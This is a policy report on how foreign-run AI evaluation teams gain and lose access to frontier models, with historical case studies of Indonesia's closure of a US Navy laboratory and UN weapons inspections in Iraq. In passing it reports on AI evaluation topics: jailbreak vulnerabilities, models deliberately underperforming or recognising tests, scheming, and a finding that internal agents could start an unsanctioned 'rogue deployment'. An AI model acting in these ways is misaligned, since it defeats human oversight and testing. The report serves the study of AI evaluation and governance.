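# Foreign-run AI evaluation teams: how they lose access, and how access can be protected

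## What foreign AI evaluation teams do and whose permission they need

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which testers give an AI system a set of tasks or attacks, record what it does, and score the result. Companies test their own systems, and government agencies and private organisations also test them. Some of these outside evaluators come from a different country than the developer. A foreign-run evaluator is an AI testing team controlled, funded or staffed by people or institutions in another country. The host state is the country whose law governs the developer, or the country where the evaluator works. The home state is the country that runs the evaluator or where it is based. For the most advanced models, the host state is usually the United States, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American.

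### What the tests measure, and why outsiders run them

Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or give expert help with a pathogen. Others measure propensity, or what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving its user. Testers also attack the safeguards, looking for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In its first published results, in May 2024, the British government's testing institute found that all five public language models it had examined were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

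Agents, models that act through software over many steps, are harder to score. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking can pass a check even though the agent made a huge mistake on the way, which only someone who reads every step will notice.

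The usual argument for outside testing is that companies should not be the only judges of their own products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Boeing, which had come to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. Two crashes then killed 346 people. The analogy is imperfect because AI testing has nothing like aviation's settled engineering standards, but the conflict of interest is the same. The UK AI Security Institute adds that outsiders can choose for themselves which risks to look for. Britain has another reason to test, because it has no major AI developer (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*) and its government can get first-hand knowledge of leading models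 only by testing those built abroad.

The main objection to giving evaluators deep access is the risk of leaks. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) accept that an evaluator with such access could leak ways around a model's safeguards, misuse the model, or carry know-how from one company to a competitor. They think confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and audit trails can probably contain the risk. If the evaluator is foreign, a leak would also cross a border, which gives the host state a reason to interfere in what would otherwise be the company's decision.

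### Levels of access

How much a test can show depends on how much access the developer gives the tester. The lowest level is the public interface that any customer uses, and most evaluators get no more than this, according to Brundage and colleagues. Testers at this level can see how the released product behaves with its filters on, but they can't tell whether a model is unable to explain how to culture a pathogen or is refusing to. They also can't discover any danger until the model is already public.

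The next level up is an interface with the safeguards removed, often combined with pre-release access (permission to test a model before its public launch). The developer supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and turns off the classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Testers can then measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Some developers also show testers the raw chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers, which helps them tell whether the model was unable to do a task or deliberately underperformed.

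Both kinds of interface give "black-box" access, meaning the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. The weakness of this access is that testers can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, or (1 − 0.0001)^1000. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat the worst behaviour found in an evaluation as a lower bound on what the system could do.

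Access to the model's internals eases this problem. "Grey-box" access gives a partial view, for example the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, which lets a tester estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. It may also let the tester fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen data, to bring out hidden abilities. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. "White-box" access opens the internal computations in full. A May 2026 post in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that evaluators now need this level because models can recognise that they are being tested, which makes conclusions drawn from behaviour alone less reliable.

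The tester doesn't need a copy of the weights for any of this. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer many of these tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. This matters a great deal for a foreign team, because sending a copy of the weights to London is a far more serious export than answering a query. The terms for levels of access are not yet settled. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box, so an agreement to provide "grey-box access" without listing what that includes commits the developer to little.

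Evaluators use internal records to answer questions about the company. These records include the developer's test results, incident reports, logs of computing use and minutes of board meetings, and evaluators can supplement them with staff interviews. The best example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. Nobody could have reached that finding through a public interface, because it concerns internal models and monitoring.

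The highest level of access is on-site work by embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with access to its staff, systems or records. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of the finished model could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It also argued that embedded evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo sells evaluation work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing holds because someone who first sees a model in the week before launch cannot observe what it did in training.

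Evaluators have limited time at all of these levels. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest assessments in Charnock and colleagues' classification take more than 20 business days.

### The main evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that works mainly from London. The government set it up in 2023 and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. In 2024 the institute announced a second office in San Francisco, close to the developers. AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* lists hiring and closer work with its American counterpart as the reasons.

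That counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the domestic tester for American developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department. It also dates from 2023 and was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The Associated Press reports that it has since been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

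METR, a private nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Most of Apollo's staff work in London or San Francisco, according to its *We’re hiring* page. Brundage and colleagues also name Irregular, a specialised private evaluator that has published details of some of its tests.

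### Four ways of being foreign

A team can be foreign by control, by funding, by the nationality of its staff or by location, and the four often come apart.

UK AISI is foreign-controlled from the United States' perspective because it answers to ministers in London, regardless of who its staff are or where they work. METR is based in the United States and under American control, but some of its money comes from abroad. It lists UK AISI among its donors and has a paid contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees advanced models. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. A rule on foreign funding might affect METR even though a rule against foreign control would not.

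A researcher's own nationality can matter as well as her employer's. US export law defines a "foreign person" as, broadly, any foreign organisation or anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. A British researcher on a work visa at an American nonprofit is therefore a foreign person, even though her employer is not. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's latest models, a ban that Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* mentions.

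A team's location can also determine whether it gets access. In September 2026, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its model Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. Taken literally, this is a rule about location, and it leaves unclear how Anthropic would treat a British government team in a San Francisco office.

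Apollo Research can count as a British or an American evaluator, depending on who is classifying it and for what purpose. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of company under American state law that commits itself to a public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). By May it had three people in San Francisco, planned an office in Washington, and was offering to sponsor visas and arrange internal transfers (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

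### Whose permission a team needs

The developer's permission comes first, because the developer holds the model. It usually takes the form of a confidential contract or a voluntary agreement. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that access still depended on developers' discretion. A developer can cancel a tester's account or not offer the next model. Even in METR's unusually deep assessment in early 2026, any company could leave silently before it had approved the release of its information. METR said that the need to keep good relations with the companies shaped the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and made METR slower to contest redactions.

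For an ordinary test, the host state's permission may be no more than the absence of an objection, so it is easy to overlook. A government can withdraw it through a binding order under export law or through an informal request. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. The request went to the developers, and no agreement UK AISI had with either company could bind the White House. According to ITPro's summary of the reporting, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that around April the Commerce Secretary invited the director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage CAISI, the US government's own testing centre. If both reports are right, Cairncross helps run that centre and also heads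 the office that asked for foreign testers to wait.

Immigration authorities decide whether individual team members can work in the United States. A tester in London who queries a model over the internet needs no American visa, but a colleague who joins the San Francisco office or embeds with a developer does. Embedding, the deepest form of access, is therefore also the most exposed to immigration law. A refused or cancelled visa removes one person and leaves the team's agreements intact, but if a small team has only one specialist in, say, biological weapons, losing that person can be as serious as losing an agreement.

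Finally, the home state has to keep supporting the work. It gives a government team its money and mandate, and can cut the budget, change the mission or close the team. CAISI, though not a foreign team for American developers, shows how fast this can happen. The Associated Press found that its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and by August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Private evaluators are less exposed to their own government, but a foreign government that funds them can withdraw the money.

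Any one refusal is enough to stop at least part of the work, because one permission cannot replace another. A contract with Anthropic, for example, does not get a researcher a visa, and a supportive home government cannot make a developer share a model.

### The forms that a loss of access takes

The causes of lost access differ in who acts and what the team keeps, but news reports tend to say the team was "shut out" in every case.

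| Form | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | The team has to leave the country or close its premises | Host state |
| Lapse of an agreement | The term runs out and nobody renews it | Any party to the agreement |
| Refusal of a new model | The team may keep older models but does not get the next one | Developer, sometimes under government pressure |
| Delay | The team gets the model later than planned, possibly after its release | Developer or host state |
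| Restriction by nationality | Certain people lose access, whichever team they belong to | Usually the host state |
| Withdrawal by the evaluator | The team stops work, for example because it rejects the terms | Evaluator or home state |

Delay and refusal are the hardest to tell apart. The White House request was reportedly for a delay, while Anthropic refused pre-release access to Mythos 5.1. But where testers get less than a week before a launch, a week-long government review has the same effect as a refusal. The team can still test the model afterwards, but too late to influence the decision to release it. Access probably also ends more often than the public record shows, because an arrangement like METR's lets a company drop out without outsiders hearing of it.

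No host state is known to have expelled an AI evaluation team. In all the known AI cases, the testers stayed where they were but lost access to a model. One likely reason is that most evaluation happens over a network, so a government that wants to stop it can go to the developer instead of removing anyone. That could change as more evaluators work inside the companies. The known expulsions so far have been in other fields, where foreign teams had buildings, equipment and staff in the host country, as the US Navy did at its laboratory in Indonesia.

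## Indonesia's closure of a US Navy laboratory, 1970–2010

Naval Medical Research Unit 2 (NAMRU-2) was an infectious-disease laboratory that the US Navy ran in Jakarta for four decades. Like the AI evaluation teams in this report, it was foreign-run. It tested blood and throat swabs, which the host state considered its own. Indonesia closed the laboratory in stages between 2008 and 2010, several years after its operating agreement had expired.

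### What each side gained

When plague broke out in Boyolali, on Java, in 1968, Indonesia's health minister asked the American ambassador for help (Oktaviani and Sudirman, 2024, *The End of the United States Naval Medical Research Unit-2 Project*). The Navy sent staff from NAMRU-2, a medical research unit then based in Taiwan. In 1970 the two governments signed an agreement that let the unit open a branch in Jakarta.

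The Navy wanted to protect American troops from tropical diseases, so it needed to work where people caught them. *The Defense Department's Enduring Contributions to Global Health* (Peake, Morrison et al., 2011) credits the unit with showing that the drugs Malarone and primaquine prevent malaria. In return, the Navy trained Indonesian scientists, led a $4 million effort against malaria in Central Java, and gave the Health Ministry's research institute, Litbangkes, a fully equipped laboratory.

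The two sides worked very closely. *GEIS at Naval Medical Research Unit 2, Indonesia* (2001), a review by the US National Academies' Institute of Medicine, describes a laboratory inside the Health Ministry's compound that had the third floor of the Litbangkes building free of charge. The unit had 62,000 square feet in all and stored about 300,000 frozen specimens. By 2006 it had 175 staff in Jakarta, only 19 of them American.

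Bird flu made the laboratory much more important. In July 2005 it identified Indonesia's first human case of H5N1, which rarely infects people but kills most of those it infects. By early 2007 the laboratory's surveillance network had 28 sites and tested more than 500 human specimens a month, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Naval Medical Research Unit 2 Indonesia Avian and Pandemic Influenza Activities*. Peake and colleagues write that until January 2007 no laboratory in the world had diagnosed more human cases.

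When the first Institute of Medicine team visited in October 2000, influenza was a priority for the US government and international health bodies but not for Indonesia.

### An agreement that ran out

Sources disagree about when the agreement expired. Peake and colleagues describe a 30-year term, which would have ended in 2000, and the Institute of Medicine also treats it as expired in its 2001 review. Khalik, a reporter for the Jakarta Post, gives 2005 in *Suspicions mount against U.S. laboratory* (2008). Oktaviani and Sudirman think the original document covered only the first ten years.

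The most likely explanation is that the term ended in 2000 and a president then extended it. In January 2000 the foreign minister, Alwi Shihab, wrote to end the agreement, but two months later President Abdurrahman Wahid agreed to talks on a new one, as The Jakarta Post reported. The talks produced nothing. After 2005 the laboratory apparently operated on the understanding that it could continue until the governments agreed on new terms.

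This made the laboratory easy to attack, because its opponents could decline to sign the next treaty without breaking one in force. It also made planning difficult. The Institute of Medicine's visitors in March 2007 found scientists trying to expand a surveillance programme without knowing whether they would be allowed to stay. A few months earlier, a US government fact sheet, *NAMRU-2 Provides Services Benefiting Indonesia* (2006), had mentioned putting the unit "on a more permanent basis".

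Some Indonesian officials had wanted the laboratory closed for years. In November 1998, months after the fall of the autocratic president Suharto, the defence minister, who also commanded the armed forces, proposed ending the cooperation, according to *History of scrub typhus in Indonesia*. In 1999 he and the foreign minister asked the new president to stop the laboratory's work, arguing that it compromised national security and brought little benefit. Critics saw the laboratory as a relic of Suharto's rule. These attempts failed, and the Health Ministry remained the laboratory's partner.

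### The dispute over virus samples

The Health Ministry turned against the laboratory because of what happened to Indonesian viruses abroad. NAMRU-2 split each respiratory specimen into several portions and gave one to Litbangkes. If NAMRU-2's own test found H5, it sent material to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The CDC, a reference laboratory for the World Health Organization (WHO), confirmed the result and sequenced the virus.

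Two of the CDC's standard procedures caused trouble. First, it returned results only to the laboratory that had sent the specimen, so an American military unit learned about Indonesian cases before the Indonesian government did. The CDC fixed this by reporting to NAMRU-2 and Litbangkes at the same time. Second, it gave virus samples to vaccine makers on request and published the sequences in GenBank, a public database, as WHO rules provided.

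CSL, an Australian vaccine company, then built a candidate vaccine from an Indonesian sequence. According to the Institute of Medicine, CSL took the sequence from GenBank and made the vaccine strain by reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its published genetic sequence. Indonesian officials wrongly concluded that CSL had physically obtained their samples. Correcting this mistake would not have resolved their main complaint. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* explains that poor countries gave viruses to the WHO system, companies in rich countries used them freely and patented the resulting products, and the countries that had supplied the viruses could not afford those products. WHO acknowledged that patents had been sought on modified versions of shared samples without the suppliers' consent. Foreign scientists had also presented Indonesian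 data at conferences without telling Indonesia.

In January 2007 Indonesia announced that it would stop sharing samples. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed "viral sovereignty", the right of a state to control viruses found on its territory, and wanted affordable vaccine in exchange for samples. That year her ministry also took over diagnosing H5N1 from NAMRU-2. After a WHO meeting in March 2007 Indonesia promised to resume sharing immediately but sent very little. A Western scientist told the Los Angeles Times (*Flu virus lab is threatened*) that by mid-2008 foreign researchers had received samples from only six of the 52 cases confirmed since the ban.

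### The closure, step by step

In April 2008 the dispute shifted from viruses to the laboratory's staff. On 23 April Indonesia offered diplomatic immunity to two American officials at the laboratory, and the next day the United States requested it for all 19 Americans there. Lawmakers and academics asked why medical researchers needed protection from prosecution, and some concluded that the researchers were spies. Khalik's report of 26 April describes the two governments as still negotiating an extension, so if a ban on the laboratory was already in place that month, as some accounts say, it must have been partial.

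The ministers took their complaints to parliament on 25 June. Supari called the laboratory useless and wanted it shut. The defence minister, Juwono Sudarsono, agreed because he thought it lacked transparency. The military's chief said that it had sent the armed forces no reports since 1996. Two days later the chief negotiator suspended the talks until the ministries could agree among themselves. Khalik (2008), in *Indonesia suspends Namru negotiations*, set out how far apart the two governments were:

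| Issue | Indonesia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic status | For the two most senior laboratory officials | For the US staff |
| Technology | Indonesians should learn to use the research technology themselves | Indonesians would take part in the research only |
| Virus specimens | A transfer agreement protecting Indonesia's ownership and giving it cheap vaccine | No transfer agreement, because the deal was bilateral and covered only specimens sent to the US |
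| Entry to the building | Full access without a special permit | Access only with a special permit |
| Review of the agreement | Every five years | Every ten years |
| Indonesian body in charge | Health Ministry and military | No response yet |

In September 2008 Supari halted all work. "The term is suspension, but there are no activities at all now," she said, as quoted by The Jakarta Post. The Foreign Ministry called the closure temporary, and one of its officials insisted that Indonesia still had a contract with Washington.

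A year later the two governments tried to save their cooperation without the Navy. In September 2009 Supari signed a memorandum in Washington for a civilian replacement, the Indonesia-United States Center for Biomedical and Public Health Research. On 16 October she formally ended the 1970 agreement. Her successor, Endang Rahayu Sedyaningsih, took office days later and defended the decision: "We had to close *Namru-2* because it was a military unit" (The Jakarta Post, *New health minister to keep Namru-2 closed*, 2009). Sedyaningsih knew the laboratory well, having worked at Litbangkes, where the Institute of Medicine's team met her in 2007.

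The civilian centre never opened. The best record of the laboratory's closure is a leaked cable, U.S. Embassy Jakarta's *Health Cooperation-Closing Down NAMRU Facilities* (2010). Talks on the centre had failed, and on 16 February 2010 an Indonesian diplomat confirmed that his government considered NAMRU-2 closed. The embassy was moving out equipment before the staff's visas expired on 15 March. It was also preparing to dismiss about 150 Indonesian employees and hand over all biological specimens, as the 1970 agreement required. In June the Navy moved the unit's headquarters to Pearl Harbor in Hawaii.

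The unit therefore legally closed on 16 October 2009, although its scientists had stopped work 13 months earlier and the Americans did not finish leaving until spring 2010. No joint institution replaced it. Litbangkes took over the unit's high-containment laboratory, according to Oktaviani and Sudirman, and the Navy kept a branch in Cambodia.

### Weighing the stated causes

The new minister cited the laboratory's military ownership as the reason for closing it, and that ownership certainly made suspicion easier. Supari accused the laboratory of espionage and biological weapons research. The US embassy denied that it gathered intelligence, pointing out that most of its staff were Indonesians who worked with local health officials. Peake and colleagues call the accusations unsubstantiated. Peake is a retired US Army general, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but the Indonesian officials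 Khalik quoted also gave no proof for their suspicions.

Military ownership alone cannot explain the closure, because the American military ran similar laboratories in Egypt, Kenya, Peru and Thailand that survived. The Cairo laboratory stayed open through the 1967 war with Israel and the seven-year break in Egyptian-American relations that followed. Peake and colleagues argue that each survivor had a local sponsor that defended it, such as the Royal Thai Army or the Egyptian health ministry. By 2008, NAMRU-2 had no comparable sponsor. Indonesia's armed forces might have filled the role, but military ties with the United States had broken down after the Indonesian army's crackdowns in East Timor. Removing the Navy from the plan did not produce an agreement on the civilian centre either.

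Diplomatic immunity made the laboratory harder for Indonesia to oversee. The foreign minister, Hassan Wirayuda, said that diplomatic status prevented Indonesia from monitoring the laboratory's staff and imports. His ministry had granted that status to 34 Americans as of June 2004, but the laboratory's website listed 21 and an American diplomatic note listed only 18. Staff turnover might explain part of the gap, but a host country has good reason to complain if it can't establish how many people have immunity. But the laboratory had stayed open even though officials had complained about immunity since at least 1999.

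Supari's claim that the laboratory refused to share all of its findings is only partly fair. The Institute of Medicine found in 2007 that the Health Ministry approved every project funded by the Pentagon's disease-surveillance programme, that most were joint, and that these activities were transparent to the ministry. But while the laboratory was open with its partner institute, it was not open with the people most inclined to suspect it. The military had received no reports for 12 years, and the CDC's results had for a time bypassed the ministry. According to Juwono, the Americans had also refused to include Indonesian military scientists.

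**Little local benefit** is the weakest charge if it means that Indonesia got nothing. The laboratory helped Indonesia confirm SARS cases in 2003 and had set up an early-warning system in which eight hospitals reported symptoms daily. Indonesian critics had a better argument about dependence. Oktaviani and Sudirman report complaints that the unit sent specimens abroad, that the unit's researchers were usually the first authors, and that its facilities reduced the pressure on Indonesia to build its own.

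Anger over vaccines best explains the timing of the closure. The other grievances were a decade old, and earlier attempts to close the laboratory had failed while the Health Ministry supported it. The dispute over samples made the ministry the laboratory's leading opponent. Michael Leavitt, the US health secretary, said that the quarrel had spilled into the talks on the laboratory. NAMRU-2 had followed WHO procedure throughout, but this did not protect it, because Indonesia objected to the procedure itself. *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* treats Supari's campaign as partly an effort to be seen at home standing up to powerful foreigners, but accepts that Indonesia had a real interest in affordable vaccines.

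The government never agreed on whether to keep the laboratory. Golkar and the Democratic Party wanted to keep it on new terms, and four other parties wanted it closed. President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono took no clear public position. Supari said he had told her to shut it if she thought it was no use, but she could not say what he had told others. The lapse of the agreement favoured the opponents, because keeping the laboratory required several ministries to agree on a new text, while one determined minister could stop the work.

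### What was lost

Before the dispute, NAMRU-2 tested specimens from about 100 suspected bird flu cases a month. Its Jakarta laboratory normally handled about 350 respiratory specimens a week, and the Navy estimated that it could process 13,000 by working around the clock. That estimate is optimistic, because the unit didn't stockpile the chemicals it needed and restocking could take three to six months.

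The closure caused only part of the loss. The ban on sharing samples and the ministry's takeover of H5N1 diagnosis had cut foreign scientists off from most Indonesian cases before Supari halted the work. One of these scientists told the Los Angeles Times that ordinary flu viruses also appeared to be going untested, and that nobody knew what they were. Indonesia had the world's highest number of bird flu deaths at the time, at least 110. It later discontinued the hospital warning system that NAMRU-2 had managed, though the Health Ministry continued a similar one. The number of outbreaks that went unnoticed as a result is unknown.

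The dispute also led WHO to negotiate a framework under which countries that share flu viruses receive benefits such as vaccines, antiviral drugs and help with manufacturing. In the interview *One world, one health*, the virologist Malik Peiris calls it a start, though it covers only influenza.

### What carries over to AI testing

The most useful lesson is that a foreign-run evaluator whose terms have expired, or who never had binding terms, may work undisturbed for years and then have no protection when a dispute starts. The dispute may have nothing to do with the evaluator's conduct. NAMRU-2 suffered because of a dispute about vaccine patents, and a British testing team could suffer because of a trade dispute between Britain and the United States.

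Who learns the results first also matters. Indonesia resented that an American unit heard about Indonesian infections before it did. If British testers find that an American model can hack into power stations, American officials will probably want to know before British ministers do. The CDC's remedy of simultaneous reporting would be easy to copy, but it would not satisfy a government that wants to see the results alone first.

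A foreign evaluator also needs someone in the host country to defend its access, and one partner agency may not be enough. NAMRU-2 depended on the Health Ministry and had no other sponsor when the ministry stopped supporting it. UK AISI's obvious defenders in the US are CAISI and the developers, but both have to stay on good terms with the White House.

Other features of the Indonesian case don't apply to AI evaluation. NAMRU-2 belonged to a rich and powerful state working in a much poorer one, and much of the anger came from that inequality. When Britain tests American models, it is the weaker party, and Americans have no equivalent of the vaccine that Indonesians couldn't afford. They are more likely to complain about the risk of leaks.

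The Navy also needed to be in Indonesia because the patients were there, and the laboratory's specimen freezers and large local staff made it slow to remove. Evaluators who test over a network rarely need immunity or a free floor in a ministry, but they can lose access in an afternoon. NAMRU-2, by contrast, kept working for eight years after its original agreement expired.

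## Weapons inspectors in Iraq and Huawei's testing centre in Britain, 1991–2020

Two cases suggest that a firm legal right is neither sufficient nor necessary for an evaluator to keep its access. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had a much firmer right than NAMRU-2, which got into trouble with an expired agreement, but they still lost access within eight years. A centre in Britain that examined equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, relied on the company's consent and kept its access throughout.

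### The inspectors' mandate in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM's job was to find them, supervise their destruction, and then monitor Iraqi industry so that nobody rebuilt them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, did the same for nuclear weapons. The embargo on Iraqi exports would continue until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied, so each report of a missing document or an unexplained warhead prolonged the embargo.

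Iraq had few legal grounds for refusing the inspectors anything. In May 1991 it accepted guarantees that included "unrestricted freedom of entry and exit without delay or hindrance", as the White House later pointed out. In October the UN Security Council approved a monitoring plan that obliged Iraq to accept any inspector UNSCOM chose, so Iraq had no legal right to reject inspectors for their nationality.

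Iraq obstructed the inspections from the start. The United Nations chronology records warning shots in June 1991 and a four-day stand-off that September, when Iraq would not let a nuclear team leave a car park with documents it had found. In 1996 some teams waited up to 17 hours to enter a site. In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside another site filmed Iraqis burning papers and dumping the ash in a river. UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and, in 1996, of Iraq's main biological weapons factory. Iraq had denied having an offensive biological programme until July 1995.

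### The order against Americans and the withdrawal of 1998

On 7 October 1997 UNSCOM concluded that Iraq was still hiding important information, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Collapse of Iraq-UNSCOM Relations* (1997). On 23 October, six days before Iraq acted, the UN Security Council threatened further sanctions, but five of its 15 members abstained, including Russia, China and France.

In *Letter dated 29 October 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, the Iraqi ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon (1997), forwarded to the Security Council Iraq's order, written by the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. Aziz gave the Americans working for UNSCOM seven days to leave, and said that Iraq would go on cooperating with everyone else. He complained that the United States meant to keep the embargo whatever Iraq did, and that Americans in senior UNSCOM posts were carrying out this policy. The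 United States had also lent UNSCOM a U-2 surveillance aircraft, which Aziz called a spy plane and proposed replacing with an Iraqi or neutral aircraft.

Iraq enforced the order on 13 November, the day after the Council banned foreign travel by obstructive Iraqi officials. This was the first of five interruptions in 13 months. The last three appear in the UN Security Council's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1999).

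| Date | What interrupted the work | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 1997 | Iraq expelled the Americans, and UNSCOM withdrew most of its other staff | Russia negotiated the return of the full team on 21 November |
| 13 January 1998 | Iraq stopped cooperating with one team because it had too many Americans and Britons | The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, signed a new access agreement in Baghdad on 23 February |
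| 5 August 1998 | Iraq ended disarmament inspections | Iraq backed down on 14 November |
| 31 October 1998 | Iraq also stopped UNSCOM's monitoring, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 11 November | Staff returned on 17 November |
| 16 December 1998 | UNSCOM withdrew its staff on the day that American and British air strikes began | UNSCOM never returned |

In the last interruption, UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, withdrew his staff for their safety, though people often remember it as an expulsion by Iraq. *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998), sent to the Council the day before, contained two assessments of the previous month. The IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated well enough for the agency to work efficiently. Butler reported that Iraq had not cooperated fully. He said it had supplied only one of the 12 sets of documents he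 wanted, and that inspectors had found buildings emptied before they arrived. He acknowledged that most monitoring visits had gone ahead with Iraqi cooperation.

After the bombing, Iraq refused to let inspectors back in. The strongest mandate available had failed in two ways. The Council could condemn Iraq but could not make it give inspectors access, and the inspectors had to leave when two of the Council's permanent members turned to force.

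### Whether spying cost the inspectors their access

In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. UNSCOM's leaders knew about only one of the two eavesdropping operations.

The operation they knew about grew out of the search for hidden weapons. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected and revealed that the units hiding the weapons also guarded the president, Saddam Hussein. According to TIME, inspectors then carried scanners in their backpacks to listen to those units' radios. In March 1998 American military intelligence agents entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and installed hidden devices that listened automatically. US officials told the magazine that the recordings could also help track Saddam's guards and identify bombing targets.

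The Washington Post reporter Gellman (1999) revealed the other operation. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and from March 1996 it sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept the Iraqi army's communications. The interception had little to do with banned weapons. One inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops. The US government kept the operation secret from Butler and his predecessor, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus.

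This account relies on unnamed officials and classified documents. Ekéus doubted it because the stations stood in the open and Iraqi agents were always taking them apart. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that the White House admitted gathering intelligence to help UNSCOM but would not comment on whether it had kept information from UNSCOM.

Spying is unlikely to have been the original cause, because Iraq was already blocking inspectors in June 1991, almost five years before the relay stations existed. The 1997 order came days after a threat of new sanctions. Aziz did accuse the American inspectors of threatening Iraq's security, but he also argued that leaving things as they were would prolong the embargo indefinitely. Inter Press Service reported that his ambassador said Iraq was acting "out of frustration". Iraq also took the Americans back after eight days, which would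 be odd if it had thrown them out mainly because it thought they were spies.

But the suspicion was more than a pretext. Anyone investigating how Iraq hid weapons would also learn how Saddam was protected, and the inspectors' most important supplier of intelligence was a government that wanted him gone. Ekéus recalled that in 1991 American team leaders had reported their findings directly to Washington until he stopped them. After the invasion of 2003, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so Iraq cannot have obstructed inspectors in 1997 and 1998 to protect such stockpiles. It probably did so partly out of fear for the regime's security. Iraq may have known about the eavesdropping, since an Iranian agent in Baghdad had noticed suspicious transmissions by May 1997.

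The embargo probably drove the order of 1997, and suspicion of espionage probably determined whom Iraq expelled. Other governments could also take that suspicion seriously. The press reports of 1999 came after the inspectors had lost access, but they made the loss harder to reverse. Russia wanted UNSCOM abolished, and in December 1999 the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC. UN inspectors did not enter Iraq again until November 2002.

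A panel appointed by the Council had meanwhile proposed two safeguards. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the panel wanted the inspectorate to use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. The panel also said the inspectorate's relationship with intelligence agencies should be "one-way only", as quoted by the Acronym Institute. Inspectors could then receive tips without giving anything back.

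The rule about employees would be easy to apply to AI testing, but the one-way rule would not suit a government evaluator. UK AISI exists partly to tell British ministers what new models can do, so it can't promise the United States that it will keep its findings to itself. It could at most agree on which findings it may share, and with whom.

### Nuclear inspection in North Korea and Iran

Iraq was unusual because it accepted inspection after losing a war. UNMOVIC wrote that its power to go anywhere at any time was unlikely to be a blueprint for later inspections. Most nuclear inspection depends on treaties that states join voluntarily, and North Korea and Iran have shown two ways out of them.

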